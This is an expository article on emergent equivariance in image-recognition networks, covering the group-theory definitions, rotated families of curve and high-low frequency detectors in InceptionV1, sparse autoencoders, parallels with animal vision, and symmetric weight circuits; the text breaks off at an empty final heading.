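# Emergent symmetry and equivariance in neural network features

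## Transformations, invariance and equivariance

Image-recognition networks often learn several copies of one visual feature, each tuned to a different orientation, mirror image or hue. The best-known case is curve detectors, neurons that respond strongly to a curved line or edge at one orientation and much less to straight lines and sharp corners. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) rotated images that excite one such neuron. As the image turned, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the curve detector for the next orientation began to fire. Together, the detectors cover the full 360 degrees.

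The network's designers had not built in any rule about rotation. The regular shift in response from one neuron to the next emerged from training on ordinary images. Such a fixed, predictable change in response is called equivariance, and it is called emergent equivariance when the network acquires it without an architecture that enforces it. A precise definition requires a little group theory.

### Groups and orbits

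A group is a set of transformations in which applying any two members in succession gives another member, one member is the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), every member has an inverse, and, in a chain of three, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but rotations by 0 and 90 degrees alone do not, because two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, which is not in the set. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a text on symmetry in network design, points out that small deformations do not form a group either, because they can add up to large ones.

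Cyclic and dihedral groups matter most here. A cyclic group consists of n equally spaced rotations. A dihedral group adds n reflections, for a total of 2n members, and the order of operations in it usually matters. For example, reflecting a letter F and then rotating it a quarter turn produces a different picture from rotating it first and then reflecting it. The notation often causes confusion because geometers write D4 for the symmetries of a square, after its four corners, while algebraists write D8, after its eight symmetries. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses the algebraists' convention, so its D32 has 16 rotations, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, and 16 reflections.

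The appropriate group of transformations depends on the images. A tissue sample can lie either way up under a microscope, so a mirrored image of it is as valid as the original, but a mirrored road sign may mean something else.

The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Under the four quarter turns, a photograph of a cup normally has an orbit of four pictures. A straight bar through the centre has only two, because a half turn maps it onto itself, and a centred disc has one. Features also differ in how far they must turn before they repeat. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of line detectors that repeat after 180 degrees and families of curve detectors that repeat only after 360.

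### Four detectors and their sum

Write x for an image, g for a member of the group and gx for the transformed image. Let f be the function that turns an image into a list of activations. Then f is equivariant if, for every image and every g,

f(gx) = g·f(x).

On the left, g transforms the picture, and on the right it transforms the activations. The rule for transforming the activations is called the output action, and it can be quite different from the rule for the picture. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) uses different symbols for the two operations to make this clear. Under both rules, applying h and then g must give the same result as applying the combined transformation gh.

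Invariance is the special case in which the output action does nothing: f(gx) = f(x).

Suppose four curve detectors, tuned to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, are centred on the same point of an image and respond with 9, 3, 0 and 1 (the numbers are invented). If the image makes a quarter turn about that point, the 90-degree detector receives, relative to its own orientation, the pattern that the 0-degree detector received before, so it responds with 9. The other responses shift in the same way, and the four detectors now respond with 1, 9, 3 and 0.

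| Rotation of the image | 0° detector | 90° detector | 180° detector | 270° detector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 90° | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| 270° | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This reordering is the output action for a quarter turn. Applying it four times restores the original list, just as four quarter turns restore the original image. The family is therefore equivariant. No single detector is invariant, since no detector's column is constant. The sum and maximum of the outputs are invariant because reordering numbers changes neither.

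A later layer that adds the four responses therefore detects curves in any of the four directions but loses the direction, which can matter. Cohen and Welling prefer equivariance to invariance inside a network, arguing that invariant features cannot show whether the parts of an object are in the right positions relative to one another.

Olah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the real curve detectors, using ten neurons and the cyclic group of ten rotations, and describe the equality as approximate. Part of the error comes from the pixel grid rather than the network, because a turn of 36 degrees requires interpolation between pixels, whereas a quarter turn maps a square grid exactly onto itself.

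### Restricting the output action

Without some limit on the output action, the definition of equivariance excludes very little. Suppose that f is one-to-one, so that no two images give the same activations. Then f has an inverse, f⁻¹, which recovers the image from its activations, and for each g one can simply define the output action as

T(g) = f g f⁻¹.

Read from right to left, T(g) = f g f⁻¹ recovers the image from its activations, transforms it and computes the activations again. Applied to f(x), it gives f(g(f⁻¹(f(x)))) = f(gx), as equivariance requires. It also respects composition, because the middle pair in T(g)T(h) = f g f⁻¹ f h f⁻¹ cancels to leave f gh f⁻¹, which is T(gh). Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Transformation Coding*, conclude that any one-to-one function is equivariant to any group of transformations. This includes an untrained layer with random weights,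 as long as no two images in the data, including transformed copies, share the same activations.

Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition for equivariance that applies to functions in general: two inputs must have the same output exactly when their transformed versions do. A single curve detector does not meet it. The 0-degree detector in the example responds with 0 to the curve after a half turn, and presumably also to a blank wall. After another half turn, its response to the wall is still 0, but its response to the curve is 9. No rule can send 0 to both 0 and 9, so the detector is not even equivariant on its own, and only the family of detectors has an output action.

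Knowing that a rule T(g) exists is of little use, because the rule may be as complicated as inverting the whole network and running it again. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, therefore argue that the rule's structure matters, not just its existence. They look for a simple rule that is the same for every image. Simplicity matters in practice because the next layer of a network consists of linear filters, which can make direct use only of simple relations. Their cleanest example is the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed image description that records how strongly edges run in each direction within small cells of the image. Flipping the image left to right only swaps the cells horizontally and, within each cell, swaps the entries for mirrored directions.

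From weak to strict, the requirements that researchers place on the output action are these:

1. Any invertible map. This is the case just described, and almost any layer that preserves information passes.
2. A linear map. Each new activation is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights that depend on the transformation but not on the image.
3. An orthogonal map. This is a linear map that also preserves lengths and angles, so that two images with similar activations remain exactly as similar after both have turned.
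4. A permutation of features. The activations only change places, as in the table above.

Every permutation is orthogonal, every orthogonal map is linear, and so on up the list, but the converses do not hold. For example, a layer might store the angle θ of a curve as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. When the image rotates by 30 degrees, this pair rotates by 30 degrees in its own plane. The output action is orthogonal but not a permutation, because neither number takes over the role of the other. Someone searching for rotated copies of a neuron would therefore find none.

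In ordinary networks, the activation function limits which output actions are possible. Most of the networks discussed here use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before ReLU. Applying ReLU gives (1, 0), and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, this rotation cannot be the output action both before and after ReLU. Swapping the two neurons, however, gives the same result whether it is done before or after ReLU. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) relies on a more general result that if every layer of a ReLU network is exactly equivariant with linear output actions, each action in the hidden layers must be a permutation of neurons, possibly combined with multiplication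 by positive numbers. For instance, one neuron may respond to a rotated version of another neuron's pattern, but twice as strongly. This result is a good reason to look for permutations, but it assumes exact equivariance, which trained networks at best approximate.

Claims of equivariance differ in which of these requirements they refer to. In work on curve-detector neurons, equivariance means an approximate permutation. Lenc and Vedaldi mean an affine map (linear plus a constant) that they fit to data. Such a map can fit well even if the layer contains no rotated copies of any feature. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, add that one can always ask whether a hidden layer is invariant, because "do nothing" is a possible output action for any layer. Asking whether it is equivariant requires choosing an output action first, and the right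 choice may not be obvious. This choice affects any equivariance score for a whole layer.

### Built-in and emergent equivariance

Convolutional networks are equivariant to translation by construction. A convolutional layer slides a small filter w across the image x and records their match at each position p as the sum over all pixels q of x(q)·w(q − p). If the image shifts by t, the sum is over x(q − t)·w(q − p), which equals the old value at position p − t after relabelling the pixels. The grid of responses, or feature map, therefore also shifts by t. This holds for any filter, before and after training, except for effects at the image border and in layers that skip positions.

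Nothing comparable holds for rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image gives a rotated version of the map that the inversely rotated filter would produce from the original image. A layer with only one filter does not compute that other map. But if the layer contains all the rotated copies of the filter, each map of the rotated image is a rotated version of a map that another copy produced from the original image. The stack of maps is then equivariant, although the individual maps are not. Its output action rotates each map and permutes the maps. At the centre of rotation, only the permutation remains, as in the table of four detectors.

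A network can get the rotated copies in two ways. Designers can build them in, as in Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant networks, which learn one filter and apply it in every orientation. Training can also produce the copies separately, each with its own weights. Olah and colleagues call the first case "designed" equivariance and the second "natural" equivariance. They point out that even copies at different positions arise naturally when the architecture doesn't build them in. A fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, learns the same striped edge filter at different positions, orientations and sizes. Convolution makes the copies at different positions unnecessary, but the first layer of a trained convolutional network still contains copies at other orientations, sizes and hues.

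A network's output can be invariant to a transformation even if its layers are not equivariant. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a network with two inputs whose first layer reads only one of them and whose last layer multiplies by zero. The output is always zero, so it is invariant to swapping the inputs, but no group action on the first layer's output makes that layer equivariant to the swap. The example is artificial, and an equivalent network with equivariant layers computes the same function. Even so, equivariance inside a network has to be checked directly, because it can't be inferred from the output's invariance.

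### InceptionV1, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence on individual features comes from one network, InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers have catalogued its five early-vision layers in unusual detail. The curve detectors described above are in the last of these layers, mixed3b, and respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but in 2020 they called their evidence that the same features form across models anecdotal.

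A neuron in such a network is one filter and its feature map, meaning the same detector applied at every position. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it need not correspond to a single neuron. At each position, the activations of a layer's neurons form a vector, and a feature may correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. The simplest direction is a single neuron, but a direction can also combine several, for example equal parts of neurons 3 and 17 and a little less of neuron 40.

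The distinction matters because many neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues traced how such mixtures may arise. In the layer mixed4c, they found a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels below windows. The network then spreads the car signal across several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Later layers can tell the car and dog signals apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

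Because of superposition, a family of rotated copies of a feature may look incomplete to someone who inspects neurons one at a time. A copy that seems to be missing may exist as a direction across several neurons. Similarly, a permutation of features may look like a mixing of many neurons' activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that tries to recover such directions. It approximates an activation vector a as

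a ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned dictionary vectors, one for each feature, and each s is the strength of that feature in the input at hand. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the layer has neurons. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying a by a matrix of weights, adding a constant for each feature and applying ReLU, so that no strength is negative. Training then minimises

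‖a − â‖² + λ(s₁‖d₁‖ + s₂‖d₂‖ + … + sₘ‖dₘ‖),

averaged over many activation vectors. Here â is the approximation and ‖d‖ is the length of a dictionary vector. The squared error rewards accuracy. The remaining term charges for every active feature, and the constant λ sets the price, so that the model does best when it explains each input with a few features. Multiplying each strength by the length of its dictionary vector closes a loophole, since the model could otherwise halve all the strengths, double all the vectors and pay less for the same approximation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs with this scaling on the five early-vision layers.

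Neither term in the SAE's loss refers to transformations, so the SAE treats the activations for an upright image and its rotated copy as unrelated examples. It may learn a curve feature from each without linking them. Researchers then have to match the features afterwards or change the model so that it learns them together. The group crosscoder learns them together by reconstructing the activations for an image's whole orbit from those for the image alone.

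## Finding rotated copies of a neuron by hand

Researchers first found feature families by examining neurons one at a time. Much of the procedure comes from visual neuroscience, in which experimenters show an animal many stimuli and record which ones excite a particular cell. Artificial networks are easier to study because the experimenter can also read every weight and compute the image that most excites a neuron. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that a neuron detects curves, four based on its responses to images and three on the weights around it. The same researchers then spent months examining the ten curve detectors in mixed3b in detail, though they had expected it to take a week.

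Calling a neuron a curve detector makes three claims that each need their own evidence: that curves themselves make it fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them; that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; and that it has no important second function. Calling ten neurons a family also requires evidence that they all detect the same thing at different orientations.

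### One neuron across its whole range

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article on another family of neurons, points out that every change to the noise was made because it strengthened the neuron's firing, so the finished image shows something that causes the neuron to fire. The image for a curve detector in mixed3b shows a curve at one orientation, with contrasting hues on its two sides and short lines perpendicular to it. The researchers also optimised batches of images with an added reward for differing from one another. A neuron that responded equally to curves and to some unrelated object should have produced pictures of both, but the curve detectors produced only curves.

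These images are extreme cases, and a neuron might respond weakly to something different. The researchers therefore looked at ordinary ImageNet images across the whole range of activations. They concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work was manual. Its average value before ReLU is about −200, and it fires in about 11% of cases. The frequency of its responses falls roughly exponentially as activation rises.

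Images sampled at random from different parts of this range change gradually as the activation falls. The images with the highest activations contain curves like the one in the feature visualisation. Weaker positive activations come from curves that are too flat, slightly turned or flawed in some other way. Near zero, most images contain straight lines or no arcs at all, and some contain curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation (the one that excites it most). The most negative values come from curves turned even further from that orientation. If the neuron had a common second function, a different kind of image should have appeared somewhere in this range.

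A sample of images can still mislead, because the activation is a single number for a whole patch of the image. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are clocks, so it might be a clock detector. Attribution helps to separate these possibilities. Before ReLU, a neuron's value is

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where the a's are activations in the previous layer, at various positions, and the w's are weights. Each product wᵢaᵢ is the contribution of one earlier activation. (For the curve detectors the formula is slightly inexact, because Olah and colleagues multiply two successive sets of weights together and ignore a ReLU between them.) The researchers generated pictures that excite the earlier neurons in proportion to their contributions. For the clocks and other images, the pictures contained the curves in the scene.

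One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four categories: curves near the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. The sample contained the same number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so it included plenty of the rare strong responses. The categories separated cleanly by activation, but many images labelled as having no curve still excited the neuron. Attribution pictures showed subtle curves in many of these images that the labeller had missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had produced afterimages that were hard to tell from faint curves.

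This explanation is plausible, but attribution is not an independent test of whether a curve is present. It multiplies the activations by the neuron's weights, which lie along a curve, so the resulting pictures may look curved even when the image hardly does.

Strong responses are too rare to see in an ordinary frequency plot. The neuron fires weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the scarcity of clear curves. They did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown what share of all curves the neuron detects, because labelling errors would have dominated it.

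Instead, they weighted each activation by its size. The average activation is the sum of a·p(a) over all values a, where p(a) is how often a occurs, so one can calculate how much each kind of image contributes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for 9% of images, 500 for 1% and 0 for the rest. The strong responses make up a tenth of the cases in which it fires, but they contribute 5 of the 5.9 units of average activation, or 85%. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contribute 55%. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The figure supports the label "curve detector" but doesn't rule out some other weak but frequent cause of firing, and it comes from one neuron and one person's labels.

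### Rotating the image

The evidence that the ten neurons are copies of one another comes from rotating images that excite one detector until the next one responds more strongly. The researchers plotted every neuron's response against the angle of rotation on the same axes, producing a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's response is roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation.

If the detectors were exact rotated copies, the response of neuron k to a curve at angle θ would be

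aₖ(θ) = h(θ − θₖ),

where θₖ is the neuron's preferred orientation and h is the same function for all ten. All the bumps would then have the same height and width. The real bumps only approximate this, but the test still excludes an important alternative. One neuron might detect the rims of clocks and another the tops of cups, and the two might look like rotated curve detectors simply because these objects usually contain curves at different angles. In that case, rotating a clock would silence the clock neuron without exciting the cup neuron.

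However, a tuning curve covers only one kind of change. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, treat the classic tuning curves of visual neurons in the brain as slices through a landscape with many more dimensions. They found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around the images that excite each neuron most, from the primary visual cortex to the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. For the curve detectors, the obvious second dimension is radius, but photographs are not labelled with the radius or orientation of their curves.

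### Drawing curves and angles

The researchers therefore drew their own curves, varying orientation and radius independently, and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and their orientation and curvature were similar to those in the neuron's feature visualisation. Changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general.

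The strong responses form a triangle in the heatmap because a tightly bent curve excites a neuron over a wider range of orientations than a nearly straight one. A complete circle contains curves at every orientation and a straight line contains none, so a tighter curve is more likely to include a piece that the neuron responds to. The neurons still respond partially to the straightest stimuli, within a narrow band of orientations.

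This partial response to straight edges meant the neurons might respond to many shapes at the right orientation, not specifically to curves. The researchers tested this with angles made of two straight lines. A curve detector responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and responded most when the angle as a whole best resembled that curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the peak response grew at each step. Angles therefore excite the neurons to the extent that they resemble curves. The researchers could not draw every possible shape, but angles were a hard test of their explanation.

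A radial tuning curve allows whole families of neurons to be compared. It shows orientation as direction around a circle and activation as distance from the centre, so each neuron appears as a lobe pointing towards its preferred orientation. As a further check, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of an artificial curve-detecting network by hand and tested it with drawn curves. Its neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

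### Gaps, echoes and fragility

The radial plots also show that the ten detectors in mixed3b are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart, but because of the gaps, rotating an image by 36 degrees does not move every response onto the next neuron. "Double curve detectors", which respond to curves at two different orientations, cover part of the missing range. When Gorton repeated the synthetic tests with sparse autoencoders, some of the learned features fell into gaps between the neurons.

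InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, and the ones in mixed3b are the cleanest. Two layers earlier, in conv2d2, some curve detectors respond to several small concentric curves at once, and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. These neurons also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. These "echoes" persist in mixed3a, the next layer, and disappear in mixed3b. They may arise because a curve and a copy of it rotated 180 degrees have the same tangent at their midpoints, so a crude detector responds to both.

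After mixed3b, neurons become harder to classify as curve detectors. In mixed4a, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd extra responses at two other angles. The images that excite it are mostly the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers consider it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, which they could not have learned from a tuning curve alone.

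The neurons' fragility is a more serious weakness. The heatmaps contain thin wisps where barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius change the activation by several standard deviations. Other families have the same problem, as early as the edge detectors in the network's second layer. The smooth joint tuning curves therefore describe the neurons' broad behaviour, but for a particular image and a very small rotation, the response can differ greatly from what equivariance predicts.

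### Other families in InceptionV1

High-low frequency detectors are the other family that researchers have tested closely. They respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred detail on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen of them in mixed3a. Photographs that excite them often show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also respond to text in a watermark, or to the brushed metal of a music player beside its smooth screen, so they are not simply detectors of object boundaries.

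The tests follow the same pattern as those for curves. Feature visualisations of a detector still showed the contrast in frequency when they were also optimised for diversity. For the tuning curves, the investigators drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied the orientation of the boundary. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees. The investigators also varied the ratio of the two frequencies, which showed whether the result depended on one particular choice of pattern. They had not expected to find this family, so it is harder to argue that they saw only what they were looking for.

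Olah and colleagues catalogue many more families, most of them with less testing. The table gives the main ones.

| Features | What varies | When the family repeats | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Orientation | After 360° | Early layers |
| High-low frequency contrasts | Orientation | After 360° | Early layers |
| Lines and edges | Orientation | After 180° | Early layers |
| Hatch textures | Orientation | After 90° | Early layers |
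| Circles | Size | Does not repeat | Small ones early, large ones later |
| One hue surrounded by its opposite | Hue | After a full turn of the colour wheel | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Colour contrasts between two sides | Hue and orientation | After a half turn of both together | Early layers |
| Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Left and right | After two flips | Mostly middle layers |

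A feature's symmetry determines how far it can turn before its family of rotated copies repeats. A line looks the same after a half turn, and so does an edge if the detector ignores which side is dark. A hatch texture, with lines crossing at right angles, looks the same after a quarter turn.

Colour contrast detectors are the most intricate case, because hue and rotation interact. Imagine a detector for red on the left and its opposite hue, cyan, on the right. Moving every hue halfway round the colour wheel changes this pattern to cyan on the left and red on the right. Rotating the original pattern by 180 degrees produces exactly the same result. In symbols, with hue h and orientation θ,

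(h + 180°, θ) = (h, θ + 180°).

Doing both therefore restores the original pattern. Four hues and four orientations, each spaced 90 degrees apart, give 16 combinations but only eight distinct detectors. A researcher who treated hue and rotation as independent would look for twice as many neurons as the symmetry requires.

### From rotated copies to mirrored pairs

Olah and colleagues report that the type of symmetry changes with depth. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers. In the middle layers they become less prominent, and pairs of neurons that detect left-right mirror images become common. For instance, one neuron responds to a dog's snout pointing left and another to a snout pointing right. In another pair, one neuron detects a human to the left of an animal and the other detects a human to the right. Olah and colleagues support this trend with examples but don't count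 how many neurons in each layer belong to each type of family.

Part of the contrast may reflect the shapes of the features. The mirror image of a simple arc is also a rotated version of that arc, so a family of curve detectors already includes its mirror images, and they don't need to be listed separately. But no rotation in the plane can turn an S-curve into its mirror image, so a network that detects both versions needs two kinds of detector. As features become more complex, more of them have mirror images that rotation can't produce.

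But that cannot explain why rotated copies are scarce. A snout could appear at any angle, yet the middle layers tend to have detectors only for snouts pointing left or right. This matches the training photographs, in which dogs face left and right but are rarely upside down. Later neurons often combine the mirrored versions. Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that meet in neurons responding to both. Other work found units in the fully connected layers of image-recognition networks that respond similarly to left and right profiles, as do neurons in one face-selective area of the macaque brain.

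### Families that do not form a group

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "equivariance" more loosely than the mathematical definition allows. Some families have missing members. If rotating the input should move a response to a neuron that does not exist, no permutation of the neurons can represent the rotation. Superposition may explain some of these gaps.

Detectors for circles of different sizes depart from the definition in another way. They are usually in different layers, so enlarging an image does not simply rearrange the activations of one layer. The range of sizes is also limited, so enlarging the largest detectable circle produces one that has no detector, whereas rotation leads from the last member of a family back to the first.

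The loosest cases involve meaning more than geometry. The catalogue includes dog-head detectors that differ in snout length, and pairs of neurons in which one detects a human and the other a dog. Olah and colleagues also mention neurons that differ in camera perspective, in a network trained on photographs of places. Equivariance requires a transformation that applies to any image, and no obvious operation turns a human into a dog and also has a definite effect on an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a teapot. Without such a transformation, researchers can't transform an image and check that the activations change as predicted, which was the strongest test for the curve detectors.

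Such neurons can still vary systematically. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) uses the term "tuning dimension" for a path through a layer's activations that corresponds to a change in one attribute of the stimulus. One example, which researchers found by hand, is curve orientation. Others, from the layer mixed4c, follow the number of pieces of fruit, the number of people and the blurriness of foliage. None of these tuning dimensions requires a group. Calling snout length a tuning dimension would be more accurate than calling it equivariance, and would keep the observation that the neurons are variants of one template.

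### The choice of neurons

Researchers who look through a thousand neurons for patterns will probably find some, and may then remember the neurons that fit. Olah and colleagues sorted the 1,056 neurons in the five early layers of InceptionV1 into families by judgement. They suspected that some families were real, but regarded many others as categories of convenience. They studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes. They also say they selected some of their illustrations of connected families because the weights were especially clean.

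For individual families, the tests answer the worry about biased selection. The supposed copies could have failed to respond when an image was rotated. Sampling the full activation range could have turned up unrelated images, and the labeller did not know how strongly the neuron had fired. For curves and high-low frequency contrasts, it is hard to see how biased selection could produce all of these results. Olah and colleagues accept that something else may, in rare cases, also make the neurons fire. The case is weaker for families supported only by feature visualisations and a few example images.

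However, testing the chosen neurons cannot show how common such families are. Measuring this would require a rule for recognising a family and a search through all the neurons in a layer, including those that respond to several unrelated things.

Olah and colleagues also checked their judgement by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If they had understood the natural families correctly, similar features should appear among the forced copies. In mixed3b they found counterparts of the curve detectors and of three other large families, which detect object boundaries, sharp protruding curves and parted fur. The network classified images very poorly because they had not tried to tune it.

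The researchers call this a successful and non-trivial prediction. It supports the view that curves and boundaries are natural templates for a vision network to learn. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary networks learn the rotated copies, because here the architecture supplied them. The researchers also judged the resemblance by eye, so the check is still partly subject to the problem it addresses.

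### Other networks and animal vision

High-low frequency detectors are the best example of a whole family replicating across networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports them in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network's layers. The exact orientations differ, but in each network the detectors together cover the full circle. They are individual neurons, not combinations constructed by the investigators. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also contains candidate detectors for three directions. Olah and colleagues report finding at least some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images. The named examples are convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016, so they do not show whether later designs such as vision transformers learn the same families.

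Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied AlexNet the way a physiologist would study an animal. They took their stimuli from an earlier study of V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system where some neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular position on an object's boundary. The stimuli were 362 images, made from 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each. The researchers analysed all 22,096 distinct units in the network, so they did not have to choose neurons by eye at the outset. For each unit that responded to enough of the shapes, they fitted a model with one bell-shaped curve for curvature and another for angular position, and measured the correlation between the model and the responses.

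Many units matched the model about as well as good V4 neurons do. The best unit overall had a correlation of 0.77 and nearly the same shape preferences wherever the shape appeared. In an untrained network with random weights, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest values in the trained network. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07. So the curvature tuning comes largely from training, and the model cannot fit just any set of responses.

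Their results also show why drawn shapes are not enough. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, several units that fitted the model well responded to texture and oriented lines in photographs, whether or not these were part of an object's boundary. Boundaries mattered more in the middle layers. In the last layer, the ten most V4-like units responded on average more than eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best drawn shape, so they probably depend on much more than shape.

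In the network studied by Pospisil and colleagues, many of the most V4-like units in the last three layers respond to rounded tops, as in balls and bathing caps, or to the gap between two upward points, as in a wolf's ears. The fitted directions of all nine example units from the fifth convolutional layer onwards lie within about 25 degrees of straight up. The researchers were not looking for rotated families and chose these units for their resemblance to V4, and several are so broadly tuned that the exact angle means little. Still, the units show no sign of the even coverage of orientations found in early curve detectors, which is consistent with the decline of rotated copies in the deeper layers of InceptionV1.

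Evidence for curve detectors in animals is older than any of these networks. Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) cite recordings from macaque V4 and experiments on human perception. High-low frequency detectors were harder to compare with the brain, because nobody had described them there. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists thought these detectors might be a feature that researchers find first in an artificial network and later in an animal.

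Mouse vision provides a close parallel. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict them. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still strongly exciting the neuron. Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two, with one side responding to a fixed pattern and the other to a texture regardless of its exact position. In about three-quarters of the neurons, the texture side responded best to finer detail than the fixed side did.

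The researchers showed the generated images to the same mice, and the images excited the intended neurons to about 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image. The result therefore does not depend only on the predictive network, which might have introduced features of its own. Ding and colleagues themselves compare these neurons to high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both help to find object boundaries. The mouse neurons have the additional property of tolerating shifts on one side only. The comparison concerns individual neurons, so establishing a rotated family in the mouse would require showing that neurons with the same division cover the different orientations, as the joint tuning curves did for InceptionV1.

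## The symmetric weights that connect feature families

A curve detector's response comes from the weights that connect it to the previous layer. If ten curve detectors behave as rotated copies of one another, their weights should be rotated copies too. In InceptionV1 they largely are, and Olah and colleagues call a set of features joined by such weights an equivariant circuit. Researchers can use the weights to explain how a family arises from earlier features, and to check the family in a way that doesn't depend on which images they tested.

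### One condition on the weights

Convolution already imposes a symmetry of this kind for shifts. Let W((a, p) → (b, q)) be the weight from neuron a at position p to neuron b at position q in the next layer. In a convolutional layer,

W((a, p) → (b, q)) = W((a, p + t) → (b, q + t))

for every shift t. The weight depends on the two neurons and on where q lies relative to p, but not on where the pair sits in the image. Olah and colleagues replace the shift with a general transformation T:

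W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

Here a and b each stand for a neuron and its position. If T is a quarter turn about some point, T(a) is the neuron whose tuning and position are those of a, rotated by that quarter turn. Two pairs of neurons with the same relationship then have the same weight.

Under this condition, equivariance in one layer can carry over to the next. Before ReLU, the value of b is a constant plus the sum, over all a, of W(a → b)·x(a), where x(a) is the activation of a. Suppose the earlier layer is equivariant, so that when the image turns, T(a) has the activation that a had before. The value of T(b) is then its own constant plus the sum of W(T(a) → T(b))·x(a). If the weights meet the condition and the two constants are equal, this is the value b had before the turn. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it preserves the match, and the later layer is equivariant too.

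Designers of equivariant architectures enforce the condition by making the network use one stored weight wherever the relationship is the same. In 2011, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio built an early model along these lines, with a single striped edge filter that they shifted, rotated and scaled. Later architectures extend the idea to hidden layers through group convolution, which gives the correct pattern of shared weights for any group. It is easy to make mistakes when working out the pattern by hand. Olah and colleagues mention that one of them took part in many whiteboard conversations in 2012 in which people made mistakes about how rotated and shifted features should interact.

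Ordinary training ties weights together only across positions, and trained networks meet the more general condition approximately rather than exactly. One neuron in a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest, and where a family has a gap, T(b) doesn't exist. Olah and colleagues judged the match by looking at diagrams of the weights, and they do not report how much W(a → b) typically differs from W(T(a) → T(b)). Distill, the online journal that published the work, describes the whole series as "early stage exploratory research".

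### Building orientation from features without one

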